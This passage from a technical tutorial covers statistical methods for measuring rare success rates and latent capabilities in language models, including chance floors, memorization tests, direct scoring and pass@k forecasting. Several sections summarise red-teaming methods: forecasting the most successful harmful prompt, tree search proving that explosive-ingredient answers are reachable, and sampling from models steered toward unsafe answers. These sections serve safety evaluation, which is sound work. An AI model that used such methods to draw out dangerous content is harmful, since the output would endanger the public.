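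Extra samples from the control help in the same way. If it had given 30 correct answers in 100,000 samples, its rate would still be 0.03%, but the p-value for the trained model's 12 in 10,000 would fall from 0.018 to about 0.0003. Fisher's test allows unequal sample sizes, and a comparison of pass@k only needs the same k for both models.

### Correcting for guesses

Evaluators sometimes want to estimate how often a model knows the answer, not just whether it beats the control. The usual correction assumes that on each attempt, the model either knows the answer, with probability s, or guesses with the control's success rate, g. Its success rate is then:

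p = s + (1 − s) × g

Solving for s gives:

s = (p − g) / (1 − g)

On a four-option test where a model gets 40% right and guessing gets 25%, s is 0.15/0.75 = 20%. In the running example, s is 0.0009/0.9997, or about 0.0009, so dividing by 1 − g makes almost no difference when the floor is this low.

It makes more difference at large k. Since 1 − s = (1 − p)/(1 − g), applying the same correction to the two models' pass@k on one question gives exactly 1 − (1 − s)^k, the chance that the model produces the answer through capability rather than luck in at least one of k attempts. For k = 1,000, this is (0.70 − 0.26)/(1 − 0.26), or about 0.59. The identity generally fails for averages over questions with different rates.

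The assumption that a model either knows the answer or guesses among all the options is often wrong. If a model can only rule out two of four options on each question and guesses between the other two, the formula gives one third as the fraction of answers it knows, but the true fraction is zero.

Training can also push a model away from the truth. In the unlearning experiments by Reisizadeh and colleagues, the BLUR-NPO model leaked the facts in 10.9% of single samples, compared with 16.9% for the model that had never seen them, so the formula gives s = −7%. A probability can't be negative, so the unlearned model can't be guessing in the same way as the control. Evaluators should still report negative estimates unchanged, because raising them all to zero would make the average too high.

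### Guessing below uniform chance

A control measures the floor directly, and the result can be well below 1/m. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested whether models can correct an earlier mistake when all they have left of a conversation is a short note. The experiments included logic puzzles with three to five possible answers each, on which a uniform guesser would be right about 30% of the time. To measure the floor, Kwon gave two models a note that listed the possible answers but contained no clues:

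| Model | After a vague correction | After a correction that located the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 17% |
| Grok 4.3 | 4% | 12% |

According to Kwon, the models declined to answer or stuck to one option instead of guessing freely. Each cell had only 24 attempts, three on each of eight puzzles. One success in 24 gives an interval of 0.1% to 21%, which is below 30%. Four successes give an interval of 5% to 37%, so Llama's true floor could be the uniform rate.

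The choice of floor can change the conclusion. Grok succeeded in 42% of attempts (10 of 24) with a note that had lost most of its information but kept a distorted clue. A uniform guesser would do at least that well 15% of the time, so by that standard the result wouldn't count as better than chance. Against the measured floor of 3 in 24, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.024. Kwon concludes that Grok was reasoning from the surviving clue.

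That is plausible, but the clue may also have made Grok more willing to answer, and more answers mean more lucky guesses. The control was the same model with an emptier note, so it can't separate the two explanations. The uniform rate is the more cautious floor. With a more heavily compressed note, Grok was right in 12 of 24 attempts, which a uniform guesser would match only 3% of the time. This result better supports Kwon's conclusion.

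### Wikipedia text the model never saw

Cooper and colleagues used unseen text as a control in tests of memorization. The tests give the model part of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues the passage word for word. The model may succeed because it memorized the passage or because the words are predictable. When it succeeds on text it never saw, the words must have been predictable, so the success rate on comparable unseen text is the floor.

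They tested the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on Wikipedia. Its training data is public, so they could tell which entries it had seen. They took 5,000 passages from entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the data ended, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. The model got 50 tokens of each passage and had to produce the next 10 or 50 under greedy decoding:

| Length of the continuation | Training passages reproduced | Floor from unseen passages | Floor as a share of the training rate |
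|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

For 10-token continuations, the model's match rate on text it has never seen accounts for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. A short match is therefore weak evidence that the model memorized a particular passage, and this comparison can't identify which passages it did memorize.

The 50-token floor comes from a single, supposedly unseen passage that the model reproduced. Its text turned out to be in the training data, so the true floor is probably even lower. Such mistakes make the test more cautious. But the floor could also be too low, because entries from 2024 may cover newer people and events, whose descriptions would be harder to predict even without any difference in memorization.

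### Ranking one passage among the controls

Cooper and colleagues also scored each continuation of the same Wikipedia passages by the exact probability that sampling would produce it. The next section covers this method, called direct scoring. The sampler kept only the 40 most probable tokens at each step.

To decide whether a score is too high for an unseen passage, they used a conformal test, which depends only on ranks. Suppose there are N unseen controls. If the tested passage were also unseen, and selected in the same way, its score would be equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. The p-value is therefore:

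p-value = (1 + number of controls with at least the same score) / (N + 1)

With 5,000 controls and a permitted false positive rate of 0.1%, the passage must score above the fifth-highest control. The test can't guarantee a false positive rate below 1/5,001, so a limit lower than that requires more controls.

At the 0.1% level, the fifth-highest control score was 0.95 for 10-token continuations and 0.0000089 for 50-token ones. A probability of one in 100,000 is therefore stronger evidence of memorization for a 50-token continuation than a probability of 0.9 is for a 10-token one. After subtracting the permitted 0.1%, the estimated rate of memorization was 1.06% with 10 tokens and 2.64% with 50, although the model reproduced the longer continuations less often.

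The guarantee has limits that also apply to controls for latent capability. It covers each passage separately, so a test of 5,000 unseen passages at the 0.1% level would still flag about five. It is also an average over possible sets of controls, and for any particular set of 5,000 controls, the actual false positive rate is probably between 0.03% and 0.2%. A passage that the test does not flag may still be memorized, since another prompt might bring it out.

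### Thresholds down to 10⁻²⁷

The team then asked how much of particular books the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had memorized. They paired each of four books in its training data with a later control book by the same author, such as *Sunrise on the Reaping* for *The Hunger Games*. They removed older text that the control book quoted, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", because the model had probably seen it in training. They then scored overlapping 50-token passages throughout both books and used the highest score in the control book as the threshold.

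The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Such numbers seem absurdly small, but a passage has 50 tokens, and 50 probabilities of about 0.29 multiply to 10⁻²⁷. New prose by the same author never scored higher than the threshold, while passages covering much of three of the four training books did:

| Book | Share of the text above its threshold |
|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% |
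| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% |

In the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one passage exceeded the threshold, and Cooper and colleagues found effectively no memorization.

These thresholds don't guarantee a particular false positive rate. Each is the highest score in one control book, whose passages overlap and share a style and subject, so another book by the same author could give a different maximum. However, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still passed when the threshold was 100,000 times higher, so much of the text classified as memorized doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

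A probability can therefore be far above the floor and still be too low to extract the text in practice. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of producing it at least once requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. So Cooper and colleagues propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the matched comparison and the model can produce it within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that qualifies word for word falls from 68.5% to 12.3%.

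### Shuffled answers in training

*Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that trains small models on false arithmetic and includes a control for every rule. It uses the 81 additions from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. Each rule-trained model is trained on 57 of them and tested on whether it applies the rule to the other 24. The manual reports no results, but the software's design shows how to build such controls.

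One rule adds 18 to the correct sum if the first number is at least as large as the second, and 9 otherwise. So 5 + 3 becomes 26 and 3 + 5 becomes 17. The control model trains on the same additions and answers, but with the answers shuffled among the additions. Its training data has the same format and numbers, but no rule links the additions to their answers.

For simpler rules, such as "add 3 to the sum" or "add 18", the control adds a random amount from 1 up to that number, drawn separately for each addition. The chance floor is therefore much higher for "add 3" than for "add 18". A control that learned only the range of offsets would get about a third of the unseen additions right for "add 3", but only one in 18 for "add 18". If the "add 3" control got 8 of 24 right, the rule-trained model would need 15 right for a significant result in a one-sided Fisher test, compared with 6 if the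 "add 18" control got 1 of 24 right.

The toolkit avoids several other sources of false success. It measures every model with the same function and holds out the same 24 additions throughout a run. Some models have already learned a made-up answer to each addition. In a few cases that answer may match the one the new rule requires, so the toolkit excludes those additions from the results. It reports Clopper-Pearson intervals and compares each rule with its control using a one-sided Fisher test, as in the running example. The intervals are wide with only 24 unseen additions, as the manual acknowledges.

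### Shuffled answers in scoring

An evaluator can also shuffle the answers after training, which requires no second model. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested whether models can combine two facts without writing out the steps. The researchers trained models on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing, then asked which city Russ's spouse was born in. The models had never seen the answers to the test questions, so they could not have memorized them.

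The models answered such questions well when they could reason step by step, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. A weak ability might still have slightly raised the probability of the correct city, so Balesni and colleagues also measured the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. To estimate the floor, they randomly shuffled the answers among the test questions and measured the loss again. A general preference for certain cities lowers both losses equally, so the two can differ only if the model has some knowledge of which city belongs to which question.

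For Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the two losses were nearly identical throughout training. This is stronger evidence against a latent ability than a greedy score at chance level, because the losses depend on the probability of every correct answer, whether or not the model produces it.

An average loss can still hide a few exceptions. If a model gave the correct answer 100 times its usual probability on 1% of the questions, the average loss would fall by only 0.046, which would be hard to see on a graph. Comparing the correct answer with the exchanged ones on each question would be more likely to reveal these exceptions.

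The result also depends on how the models learned the facts. When one of the two facts was a real one from the original training, the models often answered without writing out any steps. For example, after learning that a man named Kevin likes Python best, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language. So although the loss on the invented facts gives no sign that the models can combine those facts, it doesn't show that they are unable to combine facts in general.

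## Estimating rates too small to observe by sampling

At a success rate of one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer. Evaluators can instead estimate rates this small from the probabilities the network computes at every step, or from the pattern of success rates across many questions.

### Scoring a known answer directly

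If only one string counts as correct, the evaluator can compute its probability without sampling. They append the answer to the prompt, run the network once over the whole text, and multiply the probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens. One run, called a forward pass, is enough because it produces next-token probabilities at every position. The product is the exact success rate p.

For example, if the four tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.02, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.1, then p is their product, 10⁻⁶. Software usually adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead, since the product for a long answer can be too small for a computer to store.

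To find how many samples would produce this answer at least once with probability q, we set 1 − (1 − p)^n to at least q and solve for n:

n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

| Chance of at least one success, q | Samples needed at p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 693,147 |
| 95% | 2,995,731 |
| 99% | 4,605,168 |

Measuring p to within about 20% would take around 100 successes, or 100 million samples.

Direct scoring would also settle the comparison in the running example if the checker accepted only one string. If the scores were 0.00118 for the trained model and 0.00031 for the control, the evaluator would know that the trained model's rate was 3.8 times the control's, without needing Fisher's test or a confidence interval.

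The evaluator must compute the score with the same sampling settings as the count it replaces, applying the temperature and any truncation at every step. If truncation removes one of the answer's tokens, the product of the token probabilities is exactly zero. The score should also include the probability of the token that ends the answer. Otherwise, the score for "47" includes every longer answer that starts the same way, such as "47 or perhaps 52".

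### Paraphrases and chains of reasoning

Most questions have more than one acceptable answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely models were to give instructions for making dangerous substances. In most of their experiments they calculated the probability of one fixed sentence per substance, which they note misses the same instructions in a different word order. They also calculated the probability of a single informative keyword, given the words before it in the sentence. These probabilities are higher, but they apply to an attacker who can write the start of the model's answer.

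An evaluator can compute the probability of each of several correct wordings and add these probabilities. A sample can't be two different complete answers at once, so the sum doesn't count anything twice. The sum is a lower bound on p because there may be other correct wordings.

The problem is much worse when a model reasons before it answers. The success rate is then a sum over every possible chain of reasoning r:

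p = Σ_r P(r) × P(correct answer | r)

Scoring one chain gives a single term of this sum. If the chain has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, its probability is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, even if the model reaches the correct answer half the time through other chains.

A compromise is to sample the reasoning and score only the final answer. The evaluator draws, say, 1,000 chains, computes the probability of the correct answer after each, and takes the average, which is an unbiased estimate of p. This can give an estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, even though 1,000 sampled answers would almost certainly all be wrong at that rate. But if the model succeeds only after a rare insight, 1,000 chains will usually miss it, and the estimate will be too low.

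These estimates require token probabilities, which anyone who has the model's weights can compute. If the model is available only through an online service, the provider has to return the probability of whichever token the evaluator chooses. A list of the few most probable tokens may not include that token.

### Training text that greedy decoding missed

The usual test of whether a model can continue a training passage word for word used to rely on greedy decoding. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced this with (n, p)-discoverable extraction. A passage qualifies if n sampled attempts have a probability of at least p of producing it at least once. (Their p is the q in the formula above, not the success rate.)

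They found each passage's success rate by direct scoring and used the formula to convert it into a number of attempts. To check the method, they generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed results matched the calculated ones.

The main experiments used 10,000 examples from the Enron email collection, which was part of the training data for the Pythia models. Each model got 50 tokens and had to produce the next 50. Sampling was at T = 1 from the 40 most probable tokens:

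| Model | Extractable under greedy decoding | Maximum under sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 1.30% | 9.04% |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The maximum is the share of passages that would qualify with enough attempts. This limit exists only because of truncation, which gives a passage a success rate of zero if even one of its tokens falls outside the top 40. Without truncation, every passage would eventually qualify, so the right-hand column depends on the sampler as well as on what the model has memorized.

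Greedy decoding can also make extraction look too easy. To match the greedy rate for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, a user would need more than 17 attempts per passage for a 50% chance of extracting each one, and more than 169 for a 99.9% chance. Greedy decoding and sampling also ranked two models differently. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B but a lower rate under sampling at every number of attempts.

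A single token can stop greedy decoding from reproducing a passage that sampling can produce. In one example, the 12-billion-parameter model's greedy output matched the first 36 tokens of the target. The correct 37th token was the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose a different one. Given the correct token, greedy decoding would have produced the remaining 13. Sampling produced the whole passage with probability 16.2%, or about once in six attempts.

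Hayes and colleagues also checked whether models could produce such passages by chance. They tested the 2.8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 emails from a spam-filter test dataset that it had not seen in training. Of these unseen passages, 0.3% qualified with 500,000 attempts and a required probability of 0.9, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages. So chance explains little of the result, although the unseen emails may be harder to predict than the Enron ones. Thresholds from more closely matched text, like those of Cooper and colleagues, are a better guide to what chance alone can produce.

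### Why pass@k can follow a power law

Direct scoring doesn't help much with programming or mathematics problems, which can have countless correct solutions. The usual pass@k estimator doesn't work when k is larger than the number of samples per question. But if a test has many questions, the distribution of their success rates gives some information about larger k. If several questions have rates just high enough to detect, there are probably others with rates just below that.

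Schaeffer and colleagues explain the power law in a test's average pass@k by the number of questions with success rates near zero. Suppose the density of success rates there is approximately C × p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. The share of questions still unsolved after k attempts is then:

∫ (1 − p)^k × C p^(b−1) dp ≈ C ∫ e^(−kp) p^(b−1) dp = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

Γ is the gamma function, so C Γ(b) is a constant. At any k, most of the unsolved questions have rates of around 1/k or less, and the share of questions with such low rates shrinks only as a power of k. In the simplest case, all rates between 0 and 1 are equally common, so b = 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1).

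A smaller b means more of the questions are extremely hard. To halve the unsolved share, a model needs twice as many attempts if b = 1, four times as many if b = 0.5 and about ten times as many if b = 0.3.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. Under mild conditions, a power law in k implies that the density near zero has this form. (Their theorems use −log(pass@k), which is almost equal to the unsolved share when that share is small.)

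The theory explains an exception from earlier attempts to make models answer harmful requests. The results followed a power law for several models, but the success rate rose faster for Llama 3 8B. All 159 requests had worked on that model within the sampling budget, so no group of nearly impossible requests slowed the rise in the average.

### Forecasting pass@k from few samples

The simplest way to forecast pass@k at larger k is to fit a straight line to log(−log(pass@k)) against log(k) and extend it. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed fitting a distribution to the questions' success rates instead. With n samples per question, they can't tell a rate of 1/(10n) from a much smaller one, so they put all the questions with no successes in one group. They then choose the distribution that best fits the size of this group and the other observed rates.

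On synthetic data with a known exponent b, the new method's relative error was about a tenth that of the straight-line fit. The true exponent is unknown for real models, so the two methods could only be compared with each other. Their estimates agreed closely, and more closely for mathematics problems than for harmful requests.

Kazdan and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, later criticized both methods. The points on the straight line come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much noisier than others. The power law may also appear only at values of k larger than the evaluator can measure. They found that the fitted distribution gave too many questions success rates near zero and so underestimated pass@k at large k.

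They proposed fitting a beta-binomial model directly to the number of successes and attempts for each question. If the fitted beta distribution has parameters α and β, the forecast is:

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. At large k, the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), so α corresponds to the b of the power law. With α = 0.3 and β = 3, for example, the forecast rises from 0.09 at k = 1 to 0.67 at k = 100 and 0.92 at k = 10,000.

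They also changed how the evaluator allocates samples. Each sample goes to the question with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the question with the fewest attempts. Easy questions soon have a success and then receive no more samples until every question has one.

Somewhat easier questions can be more informative than the hardest ones. For a simpler estimator, Kazdan and colleagues calculated that the ideal number of samples for a question is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), where p is the question's success rate and k is the number of attempts in the pass@k forecast. This is largest at p = 1/(2k), so an evaluator forecasting pass@1,000 would want most of the samples on questions with a success rate near 1 in 2,000. A question with a rate of one in a billion will almost certainly remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, so its exact rate hardly affects the forecast. The actual procedure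 can only approximate this allocation because nobody knows the rates in advance.

The team tested the forecasts on existing records of 10,000 attempts per question on mathematics, programming and harmful requests. They made predictions for k up to 10,000 from at most 10,000 samples in total, or fewer than 100 per question. Their method was the most accurate for nearly every k and budget, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. Some of the straight-line forecasts gave pass rates above 100%. The effect of the adaptive sampling was hard to isolate on these data, so the main evidence for it comes from synthetic tests.

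One of those tests shows the weakness of the beta assumption. The success rate was 0.3 for half the questions and zero for the rest, so the true pass@k could never exceed 50%. A beta distribution can't give any share of the questions a rate of exactly zero, so its forecast always approaches 100% as k grows. With equal sampling, the forecast of pass@1,000 was too high. Adaptive sampling soon corrected it by spending most of the budget on the questions with a zero success rate.

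That correction has limits. If half the questions on a test have no successes in 10,000 samples each, their success rates could be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻²⁰. Pass@1,000,000 would be close to 100% in the first case and about 50% in the second. Any forecast at that scale therefore depends on an assumed distribution of the rates too small to observe. The forecast is also an average over the test, so it doesn't give the success rate of any single unsolved question.

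### Forecasting the most successful prompt

Jones and colleagues studied the highest success rates instead of the lowest. A developer can test only a small number of prompts before releasing a model, but users will send far more, and some of those may be much more likely to produce a harmful answer. They aimed to estimate the success rate of the best prompt among n by testing m prompts, where m is much smaller than n.

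Jones and colleagues define Q(n) as the success rate that one prompt in n exceeds. Results from extreme value theory, the study of maximum and minimum values, suggest that −log Q(n) often follows a power law in n. Suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in n has multiplied −log Q by 2/3, so we would expect Q(10,000) to be about 0.002 and Q(100,000) to be about 0.017. In practice, they fit the power law to the ten highest rates in the test.

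The experiments used 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested the forecasts on several Claude models, mostly with direct scoring. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, including tests with only 100 prompts, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

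A smaller experiment used repeated sampling to measure how often Claude 3.5 Haiku produced useful instructions in any wording. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but success rates were much higher here, which leaves less room for large errors on a logarithmic scale.

The method assumes that the upper tail already follows a regular pattern across the ten highest rates. It needs no assumption about the lower tail, because prompts that almost never work add little to the risk from the best ones. It also assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, whereas a real attacker would adapt to the model's answers. An evaluator could apply the method to different phrasings of one question, but it would forecast the success rate of the best phrasing, not the original one.

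### Rare outputs over random inputs

A related line of research keeps greedy decoding and draws the inputs at random. Each input then has one fixed output, and the aim is to estimate the share of inputs that produce a particular output. This share can't show how often a model would answer a given question correctly under sampling.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for this problem on transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew inputs from eight distributions, such as random English words or fragments of code, and chose output tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the tokens even once.

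Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution that makes the target output more common, then corrects for the change by multiplying each success by a weight. The weight is the input's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. Suppose an output occurs for one input in a million. If the new distribution makes each of those inputs 100,000 times as likely, one draw in ten succeeds. Each success has a weight of 10⁻⁵, so the estimate is 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶. Wu and Hilton used gradients, which show how changing an input token would affect the target's logit, to find a suitable distribution.

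The other approach records the network's internal activations just before the logits and extrapolates from them, so it doesn't need to find an input that produces the rare output. The main version splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real examples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

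Wu and Hilton found that both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and that importance sampling did better than the other. But their error measure didn't work for estimates of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They repeated the comparison with an error measure that allows zeros and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because the search had found no input that produced them. Recombining activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

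Parulekar and Liu also tested a method that estimates a rare event's probability in stages. It starts with many sets of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If one in ten passes each stage, six stages correspond to a probability of 10⁻⁶. The method relies on a simplified model of how activations vary, so its estimates can be wrong when that model fits badly.

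The best method depended on the relative weight given to overestimates and underestimates. When the two counted about equally, the staged method did best on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination did better than the staged method because recombination's estimates were usually too high. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities might accept that bias. However, these results come from very small models and single output tokens, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would perform on long answers from a large model.

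Importance sampling can also estimate p for a single prompt. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026), who sample from a version of the model steered towards unsafe answers. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. An evaluator could do the same for a latent capability by sampling from a steered model that often answers correctly and computing both probabilities by direct scoring. If the steered model rarely gives some correct answers that the original would give, the estimate will usually be too low.

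### A lower bound without a sampled success

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* describes a way to prove a lower bound on a model's success rate, p, even if no sampled answer succeeds. The model's possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds one token. A computer can explore part of the tree, multiply the probabilities along each path, and add up the results for the successful answers it finds. The sum can't exceed p, because the paths are separate outcomes and the unexplored ones can only add to the total.

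Unlike a confidence bound, this bound is certain to hold if the checker makes no mistakes. Any method of searching the tree gives a valid bound, though a poor search gives a smaller one.

In the paper, a success is a harmful answer. To guide the search, the researchers compared the model's activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers. The program favoured partial answers that were both probable and similar to the harmful ones, and explored their 10 or 20 most probable next tokens. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, two requests for the ingredients of an explosive gave these results at T = 1 with top-k at 10:

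| Model | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from sampling | Lower bound from the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0 to 26.4% | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 to 5.2% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

Under plain sampling, every short answer has some probability, so a lower bound above zero would prove little. Here the sampler kept only ten tokens at each step, which could have ruled out the harmful answers, but the search showed that they were still possible.

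The table doesn't show that ordinary sampling would have failed with a reasonable budget. Judging from the upper ends of the intervals, only about 12 answers were sampled from Phi-4 and 69 from Llama. At a success rate of 5%, a set of 12 samples would contain no successes more than half the time, so Phi-4's true rate could be almost anywhere between the two bounds. The checker was also crude, since it counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three listed phrases.

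The program stops exploring a path as soon as the text becomes harmful, on the assumption that nothing written later can undo the harm. An evaluator using the method for correct answers would have to change this rule and count only complete answers, because a model can write the right number and then replace it with a different one.

For short answers, the same search can also give an upper bound. If the wrong answers it finds have a total probability of w, p can't exceed 1 − w. For example, if the program finds correct answers with a total probability of 0.0011 and wrong ones with a total of 0.9985, the success rate must be between 0.0011 and 0.0015, with no sampling error. For long answers, the probability is usually spread over too many wrong answers for the upper bound to be useful.

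## What a tiny success rate, or none, says about capability

Direct scoring can give a success rate of 10⁻¹⁴, and sampling often gives zero successes. Neither result alone shows whether a model has a capability, because "capability" can mean several things.

### Why a rate above zero isn't enough

Every short answer has some probability under plain sampling, so even a network with random weights has a success rate above zero. If it gave all 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, it would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. If any rate above zero counted as capability, this network would have every capability the test could measure.

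Three stricter tests are in use:

| Test | What it requires | Result in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Above the chance floor | The model succeeds more often than a control that can only guess | Probably met, with 12 successes against 3 |
| Within a realistic budget | A correct answer is likely within the number of attempts someone could make | Met for 2,500 attempts, not for five |
| High enough for training | Successes are common enough for reinforcement learning to build on | Depends on the number of training samples |

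The tests can give conflicting results. In Cooper and colleagues' study, some passages of *The Da Vinci Code* had probabilities far above the floor, but extracting them by sampling would have taken more attempts than anyone could make. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' study, a model that had never been trained on the invented authors had, on average, a 62% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in 128 attempts, by guessing alone.

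Comparing the model's success rate with the floor is the right way to test whether training gave it an ability. The sampling budget matters more for a risk assessment, because a correct answer is equally useful to someone who can check it, whether it came from ability or luck. But that person could also get lucky answers from the control, so training added risk only to the extent that the model's success rate exceeds the floor.

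### How many successes reinforcement learning needs

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model must succeed before reinforcement learning makes the success common. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games. In each game, the player must get past obstacles, such as a locked chest, and has two tools for each. The usual tool, a key for the chest, works 80% of the time unless the lock has changed, in which case only the other tool works. If the lock changes 5% of the time, a player should switch tools after two failures.

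The researchers varied how often the training games showed this switch, from one in 23 of the decisions made after two failures to one in 23,000. They then ran reinforcement learning with a reward for leaving the room in time. Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch for all nine kinds of obstacle tested, 138 for none and 19 for some.

The best predictor was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched tools and won. If the chance of this in a single attempt at problem i is q_i, and each group has N attempts, then:

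expected successful groups = Σ_i [1 − (1 − q_i)^N]

Each term is the pass@N for one group, so the evaluator can compute the sum before training begins. In 400 runs, the chance of learning the switch was one in ten with 10 expected successful groups, one in two with about 35, and nine in ten with 80.

The number of groups mattered more than the number of attempts because a second success in the same group adds little. With 102,400 attempts in total, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. There were 400 groups of that size, and if 5% of them had a changed lock, the switch could have succeeded in only about 20. When the same 400 problems were shown eight times each, all 10 runs learned the switch.

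A rate can therefore be too low for one training budget and high enough for another. When the switch appeared at most once in 232 decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it. The switch became even rarer during these runs, because training kept rewarding the key. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs that started at a rate of one in 232 succeeded, as the formula predicted.

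If every question in a training set had a success rate of 0.0012, like the one in the running example, getting 35 successful groups of eight would take about 3,700 groups, or 29,000 answers. At a success rate of one in a million, it would take 35 million answers. These figures are only illustrations, since the threshold of 35 comes from models with at most 85 million parameters playing one kind of game. Some changes to the training method, such as a lower learning rate, doubled or tripled the threshold.

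The formula also counts lucky guesses as successes. In the game, every successful switch reflected the same habit, so a success with one obstacle helped with the others. One run learned to switch tools for an obstacle even though it had never tried the other tool on that obstacle during training. Lucky guesses on unrelated questions share no such habit, so rewarding them would mostly teach the model individual answers. An evaluator should check that the success rate is higher than guessing would produce before assuming that training can build on it.

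### When a thousand answers are all wrong

A model may also hold information about an answer that it never produces. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for such information, using about 1,700 questions on who a person is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which record label represents a musician. Each model answered every question once with greedy decoding and 1,000 times by sampling at T = 1. A larger language model compared the answers with the correct one.

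All 1,000 sampled answers were wrong on 56% of the questions, averaged over the models. The researchers then added the correct answer to the list and ranked the list with a linear classifier. It estimated the probability that an answer was correct from the model's internal activations after the model had processed the question and that answer. On 9% of all the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though none of the model's 1,000 samples was correct.

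The share is 7.2% under a stricter count, which also requires the correct answer to have a probability below 0.01 when scored directly. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the models practically never generate these answers. However, 1,000 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 0.3%. At the running example's rate of 0.0012, a model would fail 1,000 times in a row 30% of the time, so some of these answers might appear in a larger sample.

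The result also limits how much a user can gain by sampling. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, and choosing the sampled answer that the classifier ranked highest raised this to 23.7%. If the samples had always included the correct answer, accuracy would have been 32.0%.

### Does the classifier show that the model knows the answer?

A classifier trained on labelled examples might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model knows. Mao and colleagues describe this as a long-standing problem with the method. Gekhman and colleagues reduced it by removing overlaps between the training and test questions. The classifier therefore could not learn from its training data who a person in the test was married to, so any information about that had to come from the model's activations.

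The classifier could still have learned a more superficial cue. Its correct examples were greedy answers that exactly matched the name in the database the questions came from, while its wrong examples were random samples in whatever form the model wrote them. The correct answers that the researchers later added by hand also came from the database, so a classifier that preferred names in that style would rank them too high. To test this, one could add wrong answers from the database, taken from other questions of the same kind. If the classifier ranked those first just as often, its success would not depend on knowing the right answer.

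Chance probably explains only a small part of the 9%. With m wrong answers on the list, a random order puts the correct one first with probability 1/(m + 1). The paper's figures for questions about spouses imply an average of more than 200 different answers per question. A random order would do much better on questions where the model repeats a few wrong answers. With four, it would put the correct one first a fifth of the time.

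Ranking first is also weaker than being judged correct. When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, one model gave the answer "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58, a probability of 0.76. The classifier ranked the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", first, but gave it a probability of only 0.465. (The model did produce "Volvo" in some samples, so this question isn't part of the 9%.)

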